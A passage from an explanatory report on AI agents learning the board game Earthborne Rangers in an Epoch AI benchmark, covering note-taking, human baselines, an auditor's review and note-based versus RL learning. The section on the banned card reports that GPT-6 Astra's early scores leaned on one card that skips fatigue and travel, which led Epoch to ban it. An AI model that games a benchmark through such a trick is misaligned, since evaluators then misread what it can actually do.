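A deck has 24 cards, so if the player uses up one card per round and loses another 2.1 to fatigue, the day lasts 24/(1 + 2.1), or 7.7 rounds, which fits the figures. The agents had about half as much time as the expert.

The models also experimented too little with their decks, and they couldn't learn from their notes how good an untried deck was. Players build a deck before each playthrough, choosing from four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which makes 32 basic types. Epoch AI estimates that the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Each model used its most-used type in at least half of its practice games, and some never tried another. Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many decks as some older models did.

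Epoch then gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. This added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so bad notes were not the whole problem. A later guide, which named a specific deck and gave step-by-step instructions, helped more. The agents seem to have had trouble turning general advice into good moves, as the models in *BALROG* did when playing NetHack.

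The expert score of 20 came from one person's recollection of a recent game. Epoch then paid 15 people with varying experience of the game to play for up to 60 hours each, under conditions close to the agents', though two dropped out. The best human score so far is 21 out of 21 objectives. A sample of 13 people from the researchers' own networks gives only a rough idea of typical human performance, but it is a much better baseline than a single player.

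### Astra and the banned card

By September, AI no longer played the game badly. Epoch AI reports that since GPT-6 Astra's release, frontier models have on average done better than the median person and have occasionally matched the best human players.

Astra's first scores jumped partly because it exploited a card that bypasses fatigue and travel, two of the game's main difficulties. Earlier models had used the card but gained much less from it. Epoch banned the card on September 22 so that the benchmark would measure more than whether a model finds one trick, and Astra's published score comes from games without it.

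The ban is easy to defend as a way of testing a wider range of skills, but it also removes evidence of skill at exploring a game and finding a powerful card that others have overlooked. The best human player had used the banned card, so comparing that player's score with Astra's is now somewhat unfair to Astra.

An agent may also score well without learning from play, because it understood the rulebook on the first reading. To measure learning separately, Epoch runs each model again with only two playthroughs and tells it to score as high as possible immediately. The learning gain is the score after ten playthroughs minus the score from this short run. Both scores are the better of two playthroughs, so luck in the final games should affect them about equally.

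In July the gains were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained two to three. These improvements are real but small for the amount of practice the agents had, and Epoch calls the progress modest. Some software settings had about as large an effect. Changing how much text could build up before compaction altered GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives.

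Generality Labs, an outside auditor that Epoch hired to review the benchmark in July, had raised this kind of problem. It praised the game but concluded that the set-up held back the agents' learning. Agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. The auditor suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction and giving them many more playthroughs.

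Epoch AI rejected the first two suggestions because it considers managing notes and coping with compaction part of the ability it wants to measure. It tried 18 playthroughs, but the extra ones made little difference. The auditor also wanted tests without notes or compaction. Epoch judged these impractical because models compact several times in a single playthrough, and it offered the two-playthrough runs as a substitute. It agrees that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn. July's flat scores are therefore good evidence about agents with simple software, but weaker evidence about what the same models could have learned with better support.

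### Notes and weights

An agent that learns through notes can use a discovery immediately, as the Minecraft team did with its crafting fix. RL usually needs many attempts to change an agent's behavior, and ten playthroughs of a board game would provide very little training data. Taking notes also leaves the model's other skills intact, whereas RL made the NetHack agents forget how to play the deeper levels. People can also read and correct the notes.

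But a note helps only if the model reads it, recognises when it applies and acts on it. Even a simple note like "Deal with threats first" is hard to follow in the middle of a complicated turn. RL changes what the model does without it having to look anything up, so it suits skills that depend on many small judgements. It can also draw on far more experience than would fit in a notebook. ARC-AGI-3 suits notes well because its games have few, exact rules and deterministic mechanics. Good play in Earthborne Rangers depends more on judgement, which may be why notes have helped agents less there.

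RL can still easily beat a prompted language model at a small game. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, invented a two-player game that starts with the numbers 2, 1, 3, 1 and 2. On each turn, a player doubles or halves one number, rounding down, and any number that reaches zero disappears. One player, the Shrinker, wins if only one number is left, and the other, the Amplifier, wins if the total exceeds 20. A tiebreak decides games that reach 15 moves.

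A language model turned the written rules into a simulator. An agent then played 30,000 practice games in it using Q-learning, which here meant keeping a table of the expected return from each move in each position. Against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the Q-learning agent won 79% of games and the language models won 11%. Invalid moves accounted for the rest.

Alaswad and colleagues suggest that the language models lost because they didn't keep track of the state of the game. That may be part of the reason, since they sometimes referred to numbers that had disappeared. But the Q-learning agent had practised on 30,000 games and the language models on none, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from poor tracking and how much from lack of practice. The language models were also old by then, and they played poorly. As the Amplifier, they won 10 to 16% of games, hardly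 more than the 10.5% for random play against the same opponent. A simple hand-written rule that looked one move ahead beat that opponent every time.

Developers can combine note-taking with weight training. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes agents built on an open model that record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs in files while they play. No weights are updated during the test games, but one version switches after six hours to weights trained beforehand with RL. The best entry scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, and Frieder attributes this score to many design and training choices combined.
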